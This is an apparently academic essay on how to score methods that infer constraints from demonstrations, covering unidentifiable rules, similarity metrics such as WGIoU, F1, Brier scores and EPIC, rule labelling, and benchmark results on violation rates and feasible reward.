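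### A published case

In the conference version of their paper on exploration, Yue and colleagues report a test that shows the ceiling. A learner explores four maps of 7 by 7 cells, starting in the lower left corner and moving in any of eight directions. It earns a reward of 1 at a target in the upper right corner on three maps and the upper left on the other. Each forbidden cell has a cost of 1. A move fails 5% of the time and sends the learner in a random direction, and a run lasts at most 50 steps. In each state it visits, the learner can also observe what the demonstrator would do.

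The test compares six exploration strategies, including random moves, several standard strategies and two new ones, each with five random seeds. PCSE, one of the new strategies, needed the least data. It concentrates on regions where the learner might still earn a high reward, because constraints that matter must lie there.

On all four maps, the learned policy's reward and cost gradually approached the demonstrator's. But on the second and fourth maps, the similarity between the learned and the planted constraints levelled off below 1. Yue and colleagues explain that their method looks for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the demonstrator's behaviour. They say the planted constraints it missed "do not influence the optimality of expert behavior", and add that entering the missed cells would bring no extra reward.

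For example, on an otherwise empty map with the target in the upper right corner, no fastest path enters the lower right corner from another cell. A ban on that corner would not affect the demonstrator's choices, whichever state the learner watched it start from, and further exploration wouldn't help. The removal test can check whether this explanation holds for the actual maps. If it does, deleting the missed cells from the planted constraints should leave the demonstrator's policy optimal in every state.

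The experiment also uses a different standard from the theory in the same paper. Under the theory, an algorithm is correct if, with high probability, its estimate comes close to the feasible cost set, which contains only the costs needed to explain the demonstrator. On the second and fourth maps, the planted costs include unnecessary ones, so they lie outside that set. An algorithm could fully meet the theory's definition on those maps and still get a similarity score below 1.

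### The weighted similarity score

The score in these experiments is the weighted generalised intersection over union (WGIoU), which Yue and colleagues devised for comparing cost functions. They start from the problem that ordinary intersection over union is 0 for any two sets that don't overlap, however far apart they are. An existing variant, generalised intersection over union, finds the smallest convex region that encloses both sets and subtracts from the score the share of that region that belongs to neither. This gives separate sets a lower score the farther apart they are, but it ignores the size of the costs.

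To calculate WGIoU, one first divides the learned and the planted costs by the smallest positive value that appears in either, so that every nonzero cost is at least 1. Write $\hat c_i$ and $c_i$ for the resulting learned and planted costs of state-action pair $i$. If the two cost functions overlap anywhere, the score is

$$\text{WGIoU} = \frac{\sum_i \hat c_i\, c_i}{\sum_i \max\{\hat c_i,\; c_i,\; \hat c_i\, c_i\}},$$

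and if they don't overlap at all, it is

$$\text{WGIoU} = e^{-\sum_i \max\{\hat c_i,\, c_i\}} - 1 .$$

The published formula has a sum over all pairs inside the maximum, but the product for a single pair must be intended, because otherwise two identical cost functions would not score 1. Despite its name, the weighted score no longer uses the enclosing region, so the distance between two separate sets does not affect it.

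If every cost is 1 and the two functions overlap, WGIoU is the same as intersection over union, and the ceiling for the robot is 0.5 again. The score changes if the learned costs are larger than the planted ones. Suppose the planted costs are all 1, and a method finds only the bans on the lawn and the server room but gives each a cost of 10. The numerator is then 20 and the denominator is 22, so the score is 0.91 even though the method missed half of the planted bans. A score below 1 therefore indicates some mismatch, but it doesn't measure the share of the planted constraints that a method found, and it isn't comparable between methods that learn costs on different scales.

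WGIoU also heavily penalises methods that return nothing. If the designer had planted only the ban on the roof, the robot would cross the lawn and its behaviour would give no sign of any rule. A method that correctly returned no bans would score −0.63. With ten such bans instead of one, it would score almost −1.

### How other papers score recovery

Papers on constraint inference disagree on whether missing a rule should lower a method's score. At one extreme, *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) defines the true constraint set as every state that is actually infeasible, including those the demonstrator had no reason to enter, and tries to recover that set from demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues likewise calculate intersection over union for their mazes using the whole unsafe region, including any part that no better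 trajectory would cross.

At the other extreme, the "false positive rate" that Scobee and Sastry use penalises a method only for the false constraints it returns. It ignores missed rules, whether learnable or not, so a method could get a perfect score by returning a single safe constraint. Scobee and Sastry reduce this problem by also reporting how far the predicted behaviour is from the demonstrations. A method that missed the ban on the lawn would do badly on that second measure because it would predict trips across the grass, but missing only the ban on the roof would barely affect the score.

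*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) adapts the false positive rate to constraints that hold only with some probability. It counts an inferred constraint as false if no such constraint exists and the inferred probability exceeds the true one by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.2, the method almost never added false constraints, and its trajectories were close to the demonstrations. The paper concludes that the method recovers both the constraints and the behaviour. These two measures support the claim about behaviour, but neither would reveal a missed constraint that had little effect on behaviour.

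An earlier evaluation of the same method, in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), also counts missed constraints. Averaged over ten sets of 100 demonstrations, both kinds of error fell sharply as the number of demonstrations grew, as one would expect when demonstrators sometimes choose worse options. The fall in missed rules suggests that the learner was short of data. If it had reached the limit of what such demonstrations can reveal, the number of missed rules would have stayed level as more were added.

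*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) scores a method by the mean squared difference between the true constraint and the learned one, which assigns each state and action a number between 0 and 1. It also measures how much the agent's visits to states and actions differ from the demonstrator's. The paper's method had the lowest constraint error in all four synthetic environments, averaging 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for an earlier constraint-learning method.

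They acknowledge that their method may not find the true constraint, and call unidentifiability "a known problem". Their theorem guarantees only that an idealised version of the method ends with a policy that produces the demonstrator's trajectories. They argue from the low errors that in practice the learned constraints strongly resemble the true ones. The errors show this for the environments they tested, but can't show whether the evidence determined the constraints or the neural network happened to extrapolate in the right direction.

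A closer match to the planted constraint doesn't guarantee a closer match to the demonstrator's behaviour. In one of the grid environments, the earlier constraint-learning method had a lower constraint error than an imitation method (0.21 against 0.25), but its behaviour was less like the demonstrator's (a dissimilarity of 2.15 against 1.29). These differences are uncertain because the results varied between runs.

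Squared error has one advantage over F1 in that it lets a method express uncertainty. Suppose a method assigns 1 to the lawn and the server room, 0 to the corridor, and 0.5 to the loading dock and the roof. Its mean squared error over the five places is 0.1, whatever the truth about the last two. A method that assigns both of those places 0, or both 1, has an average error of 0.2 over the four possible planted lists. Unlearnable rules still make a perfect score impossible without luck, but under squared error the best strategy is to report the uncertainty rather than ban everything. Gaurav and colleagues don't use this advantage, because nothing in their training pushes the network's output towards 0.5 where evidence is missing.

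Stocking and colleagues plant a single constraint and check where the method ranks it among the candidates. With suitable settings, it was among the five most likely after nine demonstrations. A ranking suits binding rules that the observer can't identify exactly. If the kitchen and the archive explain a detour equally well, both will be near the top, and the method gets credit whichever the designer planted. A ranking doesn't help with a rule that has no effect on the demonstrations.

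Some papers evaluate an agent's behaviour instead of comparing rules. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* evaluates its recovered constraints by an agent's reward and number of violations, and *ILCL* (2025) uses similar measures. These measures do not have the same kind of ceiling, because an agent loses nothing by not knowing a rule it never has reason to break.

### When the planted list is too short

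A method can correctly infer a rule that is not on the planted list. *Generalizing Constraint Models in Constraint Acquisition* (2024), which concerns learning the constraints of problems such as timetables, counts a returned constraint as correct if the planted constraints logically imply it. Under this convention, if the designer had planted only "no faster than 100 km/h", a learner that also returned "no faster than 130 km/h" would lose no precision. The convention would remove part of the reason for Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's low precision, since many of their candidate norms imply one another. It would not change how the ban on the roof is scored, because no other planted ban implies it.

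Physics can also make the recovered constraint larger than the one the demonstrator used. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) concludes that constraint learning recovers what control theory calls a backward reachable tube. This set also contains the states from which the agent can no longer avoid breaking the constraint, such as when a car is heading for a wall too fast to stop. A careful demonstrator avoids these states too, so they become part of the learned constraint.

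Suppose the planted region is 10 metres deep, and a car approaching it at a certain speed needs 5 metres to stop. At that speed, the car must treat 15 metres as off limits. A method that recovered this 15-metre region exactly would have an intersection over union of only 0.67 with the planted one, because its precision would fall even though its recall was perfect. The larger region also depends on the car's brakes, so the paper warns against simply transferring a learned constraint to a system with different dynamics.

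Scobee and Sastry handle the same difficulty inside their model, at least when each action has only one possible outcome. When they impose a constraint, they also forbid every action that leads to a state with no permitted actions left, and repeat this until there are no more such actions to forbid. The planted constraint and its extended version therefore predict the same behaviour. Demonstrations can't be used to distinguish them, so a fair comparison would have to treat them as the same answer.

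### Is the loss unfair?

The argument that these scores are unfair assumes that a recovery score is meant to measure how well a method infers rules from the evidence, and that no method can infer what the evidence leaves open. If both assumptions are true, a method loses marks on undetermined rules because of limits in the evidence, not in the method.

People who want to use the inferred rules may reject the premise about purpose. A building's owner wants the robot to stay out of the loading dock, and if it goes in, the harm is the same whether the evidence was missing or the method overlooked it. That is a good reason to track missed rules, but recall is a poor measure of the harm they do. It deducts as much for missing the ban on the roof as for missing the ban on the dock, although a robot that treated both as open would use the roof only if the corridor and the dock were both closed.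 It also treats a method that flags the dock as uncertain like one that declares it open, although the owner could respond to a flag by saying whether the dock is off limits.

The premise about what methods can infer is too strong, because methods also use prior assumptions. If real building managers tend to forbid outdoor places together, a method that assumes this is better, because it will be right about the roof more often than one that doesn't. The gain can be large. If designers forbid each undetermined place with probability 0.9, the method that bans everything unseen has an average F1 of 0.97 in the robot example, compared with 0.69 for the method that returns only identifiable bans. If the probability is 0.1, the averages are 0.70 and 0.96 respectively.

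However, a method scores better on these figures when its assumptions match the designer's habits, which may have little to do with real rules. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists ten simulated robot tasks with planted constraints, and three of them share the same constraint, a ban on moving back beyond −3. A method with a built-in preference for −3 would do well on those three without learning anything from the demonstrations. One way to expose this is to run the method with no demonstrations, since whatever it then gets right is due to its assumptions.

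The premise that no method can infer an undetermined rule from the demonstrations is true by definition, but only under a given set of assumptions. These have to be stated because they affect how many rules count as learnable. If we assume the robot sometimes takes a worse route, with $\beta = 1$, 24 trips give the ban on the loading dock a Bayes factor of 20. A researcher might reasonably count that ban as learnable too, which would raise the maximum recall from 0.5 to 0.75.

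The undeserved loss can matter even though every method faces the same ceiling. It doesn't affect comparisons of recall on a single testbed, as long as no method guesses. But it matters for F1 and intersection over union, which can reverse a ranking, and whenever guesses earn marks. It can also matter for recall if a paper averages over several testbeds. Suppose all the rules are identifiable in one testbed but only half are in another. One method finds all the identifiable rules in the first testbed and half of those in the second, and another method does the opposite. Each has found on average three quarters of what it could have found, but their average recalls are 0.625 and 0.5, because the testbed with the lower ceiling counts for half as much.

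A shared ceiling also makes a score hard to interpret on its own. An intersection over union of 0.5 may be the best any method could achieve without guessing in one testbed and a poor result in another. In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues compare learned and planted maps by eye and conclude that there is "plenty of room for improvement". They may well be right, since most of the learned constraints were larger than the planted ones, which a ceiling on recall can't explain. But we can't tell how much room there is without knowing which cells the demonstrations settled. The demonstrations may have left some of the extra cells open, in which case they neither supported nor contradicted forbidding them.

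It is therefore unfair to measure inference against the full list of planted rules, particularly with F1 or intersection over union. The rules a method misses may still be important.

### Inference, evidence and safety

Much of the disagreement arises because people want a single number to answer three questions: how well the method used the evidence, whether the evidence was sufficient, and whether an agent using the result would be safe. Recall mixes up the answers to the questions about the method and the evidence. Let $g$ be the number of identifiable planted rules that the method found, and $h$ the number of other planted rules that it returned without sufficient evidence. Then

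$$\text{recall} = \frac{g}{k} \cdot \frac{k}{n} + \frac{h}{n} .$$

The fraction $g/k$ measures inference, $k/n$ measures the evidence, and $h/n$ is the contribution of guesses, whether lucky or well informed. The method that returns only the bans on the lawn and the server room has a recall of $1 \times 0.5 + 0 = 0.5$. If every route had been cheaper than the corridor, all four bans would have been identifiable, and a method that found only two of them would also have had a recall of $0.5 \times 1 + 0 = 0.5$. A better method would help in the second case, but the first case calls for different demonstrations.

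Whether an agent is safe depends on the tasks it faces. While the corridor is open, a robot that knows only the two identifiable bans breaks no rules, despite a recall of 0.5. If the corridor closes, it will drive through the loading dock. A robot that bans everything unseen will stay where it is. That is correct if the dock and the roof are both forbidden, but if either is allowed, the robot fails its task unnecessarily. Its recall is perfect in both cases, because recall does not count the places a method wrongly forbids.

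## Scoring only what the demonstrations settle

To judge inference alone, a tester can exclude from the score any rule that the demonstrations don't settle. The tester has to work out which rules those are, and the answer key then records what the evidence supports instead of which rules were planted.

### The labelling procedure

The tester first fixes the assumptions: how the demonstrator chooses, what the observer knows about its goal and costs, which rules the designer could have imposed, and which tasks the demonstrator performed. These assumptions determine which rule sets are consistent with the observed behaviour. The tester then labels each candidate rule. A rule is required if every consistent rule set contains it, excluded if none does, and undetermined otherwise. A required rule can be a prohibition, since "required" means only that the behaviour cannot be explained without it.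 A method earns marks for returning required rules and for leaving out excluded ones.

The robot with five routes has 32 possible rule sets, of which 4 are consistent with its trips through the corridor. The bans on the lawn and the server room are required, a ban on the corridor is excluded, and the bans on the loading dock and the roof are undetermined. A method that returns only the two required bans now has a recall of 1 instead of 0.5.

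The tester can't list every rule set when there are many candidate rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's 68 possible norms, for example, would give about $3 \times 10^{20}$ sets. But the tester only needs to know, for each rule, whether some consistent sets contain it and others lack it. The planted list is itself consistent, so for each planted rule the tester only has to look for a consistent set without it, and for each other candidate, a consistent set with it.

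The removal test often finds such a set at once, because the planted list stays consistent when any one of its non-binding rules is removed. If a planted rule is binding, the tester must still check that no other combination of rules would explain the detour.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, label states in this way. As in the 2018 paper by Chou and colleagues, a state is guaranteed unsafe if every constraint that fits the demonstrations makes it unsafe. Their 2020 program also runs the opposite test, for guaranteed-safe states, and returns "unsure" if a state passes neither test. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) uses the same definitions of guaranteed safe and unsafe states.

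The 2020 paper by Chou and colleagues uses these labels for planning. A planner can keep to guaranteed-safe states or, if they don't contain a path to the goal, at least avoid the guaranteed-unsafe ones. Using the labels to score other methods is a small extension. The paper proves that the guaranteed labels are never wrong if the observer knows the constraint's form and the demonstrations satisfy the assumed optimality conditions. The true constraint is then one of the consistent ones, so anything that holds under all of them must be true. For the same reason, a required rule is always true of the demonstrator if the tester's assumptions are correct.

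The labels don't all depend on the same assumptions. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) sorts policies into guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe and neither, without knowing what the demonstrators wanted. The guaranteed-safe set assumes only that the demonstrators obeyed the constraints. The guaranteed-unsafe set also assumes that they were optimal and had real preferences, because if they were indifferent between all outcomes, any policy outside the guaranteed-safe set might be safe too. The paper proves that neither set can grow without losing its guarantee. Similarly, the corridor's label depends only on the robot's obedience, while the labels for the lawn and the server room also depend on its wanting the cheapest permitted route.

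A tester can mislabel a rule that another rule implies. If the demonstrations prove that a car has a speed limit of 100 km/h, a tester who treats a limit of 130 as a separate entry will label it undetermined. Writing out each rule set with everything it implies fixes this, because the limit of 130 is then required too.

### Evidence about combinations of rules

Labels for single rules can't capture everything the demonstrations show. When the robot also has a route through the kitchen and the archive, its trips show that at least one of the two is forbidden. Each ban is undetermined on its own, so a method that declares both places open contradicts the evidence but loses no marks. Only 12 rule sets are consistent with the demonstrations, but the labels allow 16, because they also allow the four that leave both places open.

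One remedy is to check the method's answer as a whole. The tester works out what the assumed demonstrator would do under the returned rules and compares the result with the demonstrations. If the returned rules leave both the kitchen and the archive open, the robot takes the new route instead of the corridor, so the answer fails. This check requires solving only one planning problem, but it gives no partial credit.

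The tester can also score statements instead of rules. Each route that is better than the demonstrated one gives a statement of the form "at least one of these places is forbidden", the form Chou and colleagues used for the conditions in their 2018 integer program. The six routes give three statements: the lawn is forbidden, the server room is forbidden, and the kitchen or the archive is forbidden. A method that returns only the bans on the lawn and the server room satisfies two of the three. Adding a ban on either the kitchen or the archive satisfies the third, whichever one the designer planted.

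The tester should drop any statement that follows from a shorter one. Otherwise, ten easy routes across the lawn would make the lawn ban count ten times as much as the server room ban.

### Claims about undetermined rules

The tester must also decide how to score a method's claims about undetermined rules. A plain list of bans can't show uncertainty, so the method needs to be able to output "forbidden", "permitted" or "undetermined", or give a probability.

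The tester could ignore such claims, count them as unsupported, or score the probabilities that a method gives them. The table compares these options for three methods that all label the lawn, the server room and the corridor correctly. In the last column, each of the two undetermined bans is assumed to have a 50% chance of being a real rule, and a definite answer counts as a probability of 0 or 1.

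| Answer for the loading dock and the roof | Settled places correct | Unsupported claims | Average Brier score for the two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetermined, with probability 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both permitted | 3 of 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both forbidden | 3 of 3 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the tester ignores claims about undetermined places, all three methods tie. This fairly measures what they learned from the demonstrations, but it doesn't penalise them for inventing bans. On the map with 20 proven bans and 100 undetermined places, a method could forbid all 100 without lowering its score and leave an agent with very little room to move.

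Counting unsupported claims prevents this and penalises an unfounded "permitted" as much as an unfounded "forbidden". Methods that follow the minimality convention make unfounded "permitted" claims if they treat everything they leave out as permitted. But the count is too strict on methods that use prior knowledge. A method that bans the roof because real buildings usually do would be penalised as much as one that guessed at random.

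The Brier score, which Brier (1950) introduced for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, lets a method say how sure it is. If the method gives a rule probability $p$, its score is $(p-1)^2$ when the rule is on the planted list and $p^2$ when it isn't. Lower scores are better. For a coin-toss rule, an answer of 0.5 costs 0.25 either way. An answer of 1 costs 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so it costs 0.5 on average. If designers plant the rule with probability $q$, the average cost is

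$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q) .$$

This is lowest when $p = q$, so a method does best by stating what it really expects. F1, by contrast, rewarded guessing.

A single planted list is a poor test of probabilities, though, because a bold guess may happen to be right. With two coin-toss rules, a method that answers 1 for both beats one that answers 0.5 for both a quarter of the time. With ten, it still wins about one time in 18. The tester can remove this luck by scoring the same answer against every consistent rule set and averaging the scores. The method doesn't need to be run again, because all these rule sets would have produced the same demonstrations.

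The average depends on how much weight each rule set gets, which amounts to an assumption about designers. If designers forbid 90% of undetermined places, a method that answers 0.9 will receive an average penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one that answers 0.5. The first method's advantage comes from better information about designers, not from the demonstrations, so it should be reported separately from the score for settled rules.

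Separate probabilities for each rule still don't capture the link between the kitchen and the archive. If the three combinations that the demonstrations allow are equally likely, each place has a 2/3 probability of being forbidden. A method that gives these probabilities but treats the bans as independent implies a 1/9 chance that both places are open, which the demonstrations rule out. The tester can catch this error by also asking for the probability that at least one place is forbidden. The correct answer, 1, receives no penalty, while the independent method's answer, 8/9, receives a penalty of about 0.01.

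### Methods that return several answers

Instead of giving probabilities, a method can return several lists of rules that would each explain the behaviour. Checking whether the planted list is among them is not enough, because a method could pass by returning every possible list.

In their work on exploration, Yue and colleagues define success so that this wouldn't work. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the exact set of feasible cost functions and $\hat{\mathcal{C}}$ the set that the method estimates. In outline, the criterion requires both

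$$\text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C} \text{ there is a } \hat c \in \hat{\mathcal{C}} \text{ with } d(c,\hat c) \le \varepsilon$$

and

$$\text{for every } \hat c \in \hat{\mathcal{C}} \text{ there is a } c \in \mathcal{C} \text{ with } d(c,\hat c) \le \varepsilon .$$

The distance $d$ compares the total discounted cost under each of the two functions when an agent takes an action and then follows an optimal policy. The number $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, and both conditions must hold with at least a stated probability. Yue and colleagues call the first condition completeness, because the method must not miss any function that could be the true one, and the second accuracy, because it must not add functions that are far from all of those. They adapted both conditions from work on learning rewards.

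Because their set $\mathcal{C}$ leaves out unnecessary costs, a method could meet the criterion without reporting any uncertainty about the loading dock. But the same two conditions work if $\mathcal{C}$ contains every consistent rule set. For the robot with five routes, let the distance between two rule sets be the number of places on which they differ.

| Rule sets the method returns | Completeness error | Accuracy error |
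|---|---|---|
| The smallest consistent set | 2 | 0 |
| The smallest and the largest consistent sets | 1 | 0 |
| All 4 consistent sets | 0 | 0 |
| All 16 sets that permit the corridor | 0 | 2 |

The completeness error is the largest distance from any consistent set to the nearest returned set. The accuracy error is the largest distance from any returned set to the nearest consistent set. A method that returns only the smallest consistent set has no accuracy error, but it misses two bans if the dock and the roof are both forbidden. Also returning the largest consistent set halves the completeness error, which could help when there are too many consistent sets to list.

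*Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, ICLR 2025) presents a method for finding several feasible constraints so that users can choose among them. Earlier methods check each candidate by training a new policy under it, which Zhao and colleagues call computationally intractable for a whole set. They instead train a diffusion model, which generates trajectories by gradually removing noise, on recordings of experts and non-experts. To check a candidate, they steer the model, without retraining it, towards trajectories with a high reward and a low cost under that candidate. They keep the candidate if the result matches an expert's trajectory. An extra training term then pushes the next candidate to assign different costs from the constraints already found.

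Most of the evaluation measures how well an agent performs with a learned constraint, using its total reward, its total cost, and the reward it earns before its first violation. In three mazes, the agent earned the full reward of 1 with an average cost of at most 0.01. A simulated running robot that was not allowed to move backwards earned a reward of 5,298 before its first violation, compared with 3,829 for the next best method. The maze results are for only one constraint from the set. Zhao and colleagues chose the one they had found under the strongest pressure towards sparsity, to allow a fair comparison with methods that prefer small constraints.

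Zhao and colleagues measure diversity by comparing the costs that different constraints assign to the same trajectories. Their method produced a wider spread of costs than adding random noise to a learned constraint or restarting from random values. The spread was much larger for trajectories that broke the planted constraint than for expert trajectories. They explain that the cost of a bad trajectory only has to exceed a threshold, so it can vary freely above that threshold.

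That freedom makes the spread a weak measure of diversity. If the threshold is near zero, costs of 5 and 50 both forbid a trajectory, so two constraints can differ greatly on this measure while forbidding exactly the same trajectories. It would be more useful to know whether some constraints in the set forbid places like the loading dock while others allow them, and whether any constraint in the set is close to the planted one.

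Zhao and colleagues also show that different constraints lead to different behaviour in the robot tasks. For example, the running robot covers different distances. The diversity is real, but it raises a doubt about feasibility, because all constraints that exactly explain an optimal demonstrator should lead to the same behaviour in the tasks it demonstrated, apart from ties. Either some of the constraints fit only approximately, or the diffusion model doesn't always find the best trajectory.

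### Distances between rewards

Researchers who infer rewards have the same problem and have developed distances between rewards that ignore some differences that don't matter. The main one is potential shaping, which adds $\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ to the reward for going from state $s$ to the next state $s'$, for any function $\Phi$ of the state. In the discounted sum of rewards, these terms cancel except for the one at the start, which is the same for every policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that if a demonstrator chooses with Boltzmann noise, behaviour identifies the reward only up to such changes. It also proves that every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

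Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore proposed a distance called EPIC. It first replaces each reward function with a standard version from which the effect of shaping has been removed. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over a chosen distribution of transitions, and converts it to a distance between 0 and 1:

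$$\text{EPIC distance} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}} .$$

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its correlation with another reward, so EPIC ignores differences of scale too. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) generalised the approach in *STARC*. Their distances also standardise and rescale the rewards, but they use the dynamics of the actual environment. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it gives upper and lower bounds on how much an agent could lose by optimising one reward instead of the other.

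The general approach of deciding which differences don't matter and measuring only the rest suits rules well. But these particular distances would not solve the problem of non-binding rules, because they ignore only changes that leave the ranking of all policies the same. A ban on the roof leaves the robot's best route the same but changes the ranking of its other routes. If we write each ban as a penalty of 100 and give the five routes equal weight, the EPIC distance between the designer's four bans and the two identifiable ones is 0.56, although the robot takes the corridor every time under both lists.

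Another approach from the literature on rewards is to choose one member of each equivalence class by convention, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls a normalisation. Economists, for instance, often set the reward for doing nothing to zero. The tester can compare the recovered reward fairly with the true reward if both are normalised in the same way.

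For rules, the minimality convention could serve as the normalisation. If a method looks for the smallest rule set, the tester would compare its output with a smallest consistent set instead of the planted list. Deleting the non-binding rules from the planted list does not always produce one, as the kitchen and canteen example showed, so the tester would have to find the smallest sets separately and accept any of them.

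### Equivalence classes in causal discovery

Causal discovery provides a closer parallel. Researchers try to recover a graph whose arrows show which variables directly influence which, using only data on how the variables vary together. Graphs that imply the same pattern of statistical independence belong to one Markov equivalence class. For example, $X \to Y \to Z$, $X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow Z$ and $X \leftarrow Y \to Z$ are equivalent because in all three, $X$ and $Z$ are independent once $Y$ is known. The graph $X \to Y \leftarrow Z$ implies a different pattern and belongs to another class. Verma and Pearl (1990) proved in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have arrows between the same pairs of variables and contain the same "colliders", where arrows from two variables that aren't directly connected meet at a third.

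A single graph can represent the whole class, with an arrow where all members agree on the direction and a plain line where they don't. *The Max-Min Hill-Climbing Bayesian Network Structure Learning Algorithm* (Tsamardinos, Brown and Aliferis, 2006) compares such graphs by counting the lines that someone would have to add, remove or redirect to turn one into the other. If the true graph is $X \to Y \to Z$ and a method returns $X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow Z$, comparing them directly gives two errors, but converting both to class graphs first gives none.

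Labels for rules work in much the same way, with "undetermined" in place of a plain line. But the class graph also shows how uncertain items constrain each other. In the example, two plain lines allow four combinations of directions, but a fixed convention excludes the one that creates a new collider, leaving the three equivalent graphs. Rules have no such general convention, so the tester has to write out statements such as "the kitchen or the archive is forbidden".

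A more important difference is that equivalent graphs always have the same number of connections, while the robot's consistent rule sets contain between two and four bans. Causal researchers usually assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph. This rules out arrows whose effects are zero or happen to cancel out. The equivalent assumption for rules would be that every planted rule affects behaviour, which is often false. Rules therefore require a label for items that may or may not exist, whereas under faithfulness an ideal causal method is unsure only about directions.

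### The costs of labelling

Finding the labels can be slow, even with one search per rule, because each search may have to consider many combinations of the other rules. Finding them is much easier if the constraint has a simple form. The 2020 method by Chou and colleagues took 17.2 seconds to fit 15 unknown numbers for a robot arm that serves drinks, using five demonstrations by people in virtual reality.

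For some constraints, their exact problem is still too slow to solve because it multiplies unknown quantities together. They replace each product with a single new unknown, which makes the problem easier but admits some constraints that don't fit the demonstrations. The labels remain correct, because anything true of every constraint in the larger collection is also true of those that fit, but the program returns "unsure" more often.

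A tester can also run a random search for a consistent set that lacks a planted rule. Finding one proves that the rule is undetermined. If neither the easier problem nor the search settles a rule, the tester should report it as unlabelled.

The labels also depend on what the observer assumes about the demonstrator. In one test, Chou and colleagues used demonstrations of paths around a box-shaped obstacle. Part of the box is guaranteed unsafe if the observer assumes that no permitted path is better than the one demonstrated. But if they assume only that no small change would improve the path, no area is guaranteed unsafe, because a barrier as thin as a line would explain the detour. Under this weaker assumption, none of the robot's bans would be identifiable either, since no small change to the corridor route improves it.

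Uncertainty about the demonstrator's goal has a similar effect, but the number of unknowns matters less than the behaviour they allow. In another test, the observer didn't know two weights in the function the demonstrator minimised when choosing a path, and the weights could be positive or negative. The demonstrator might therefore have wanted the longest path, so the observer could not guarantee that any state was safe or unsafe. With 20 unknown weights that all had to be positive, the observer recovered the whole constraint.

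The same dependence exists for rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the equivalence class of potential shaping follows from assuming a particular kind of randomness, and may not be correct under other assumptions or with safety constraints.

With a noisy demonstrator, the tester also has to choose a threshold, because no rule set is ruled out unless the demonstrator breaks one of its rules. Suppose a rule counts as required once its probability reaches 95%. If $\beta = 1$, the bans on the loading dock and the roof both become required after enough corridor trips, but a tester who assumes an optimal robot would leave both undetermined forever. The choice of model could favour methods that make the same assumption, so a careful tester would score methods under more than one model.

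Demonstrators may also differ in skill. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer rewards from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated level of suboptimality. They keep only the rewards that fit every demonstrator, so adding data can only shrink the set. If a tester does the same with rules, adding demonstrations can't make a settled rule undetermined.

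However, this means the number of scored rules can grow with the data. If a new task settled the dock ban and a method still returned only the bans on the lawn and the server room, its recall would fall from 2 of 2 to 2 of 3, because it would have missed a rule that the new evidence showed. Graphs of such scores against the number of demonstrations are therefore easy to misread.

### What to report beside the score

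A perfect score may show little about a method. If a designer plants 50 rules and the demonstrations settle only one, a method that finds that one has a recall of 1. If they settle none, recall is undefined, and the testbed can show only whether the method invents rules. The tester should therefore report the share of planted rules that are identifiable alongside the score, and give the counts as well. The counts matter because recall can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 when just two rules are identifiable.

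Required and excluded rules also need separate scores, because the excluded ones are often trivial. On the 5 by 5 grid that Chou and colleagues used in 2018, four demonstrations settled 23 cells, 17 of which were safe because a demonstrator had visited them. A method that labelled every cell safe would be right about 74% of the settled cells but miss all six unsafe ones.

The method that returns only the bans on the lawn and the server room finds both required bans and bans no excluded place. A complete report of this result would also state that 2 of the 4 planted bans were identifiable and that the labels assume an optimal demonstrator with known costs.

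## Testing learned rules in changed environments

A robot that knows only the bans on the lawn and the server room has found every ban that can be inferred from its demonstrator's trips through the corridor. Its perfect score on those bans doesn't show what it will do when the corridor is closed. To find out, a tester has to run the robot with the corridor closed and record how much reward it earns and how often it breaks a planted rule.

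### Reward and violations in the original task

In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues train an agent under each inferred constraint and report its violation rate per run and its feasible cumulative reward. They define the second measure as the total reward the agent collects before its first violation, but their tables describe it as the reward from runs without any violation. An agent that breaks the rule on the last step of a long run keeps nearly all its reward under the first definition and none under the second.

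In two of the benchmark's tasks, a simulated car drives among traffic reconstructed from recordings of German motorways. The planted rule is a 40 m/s speed limit in the first task and a gap of at least 20 metres to other cars in the second. The table gives results for four methods. GACL adds a penalty to the reward, BC2L trains a classifier, MECL uses the maximum-entropy model, and VICRL learns a probability distribution over constraints.

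| Method | Violation rate, speed | Feasible reward, speed | Violation rate, gap | Feasible reward, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| BC2L | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| MECL | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| VICRL | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

GACL has the fewest violations and by far the lowest reward. Liu and colleagues explain that its car leaves the road much more often than the others do. Someone who saw only the violation rates would pick the worst driver. (The rewards of the other three methods vary too much between runs to rank them with confidence.)

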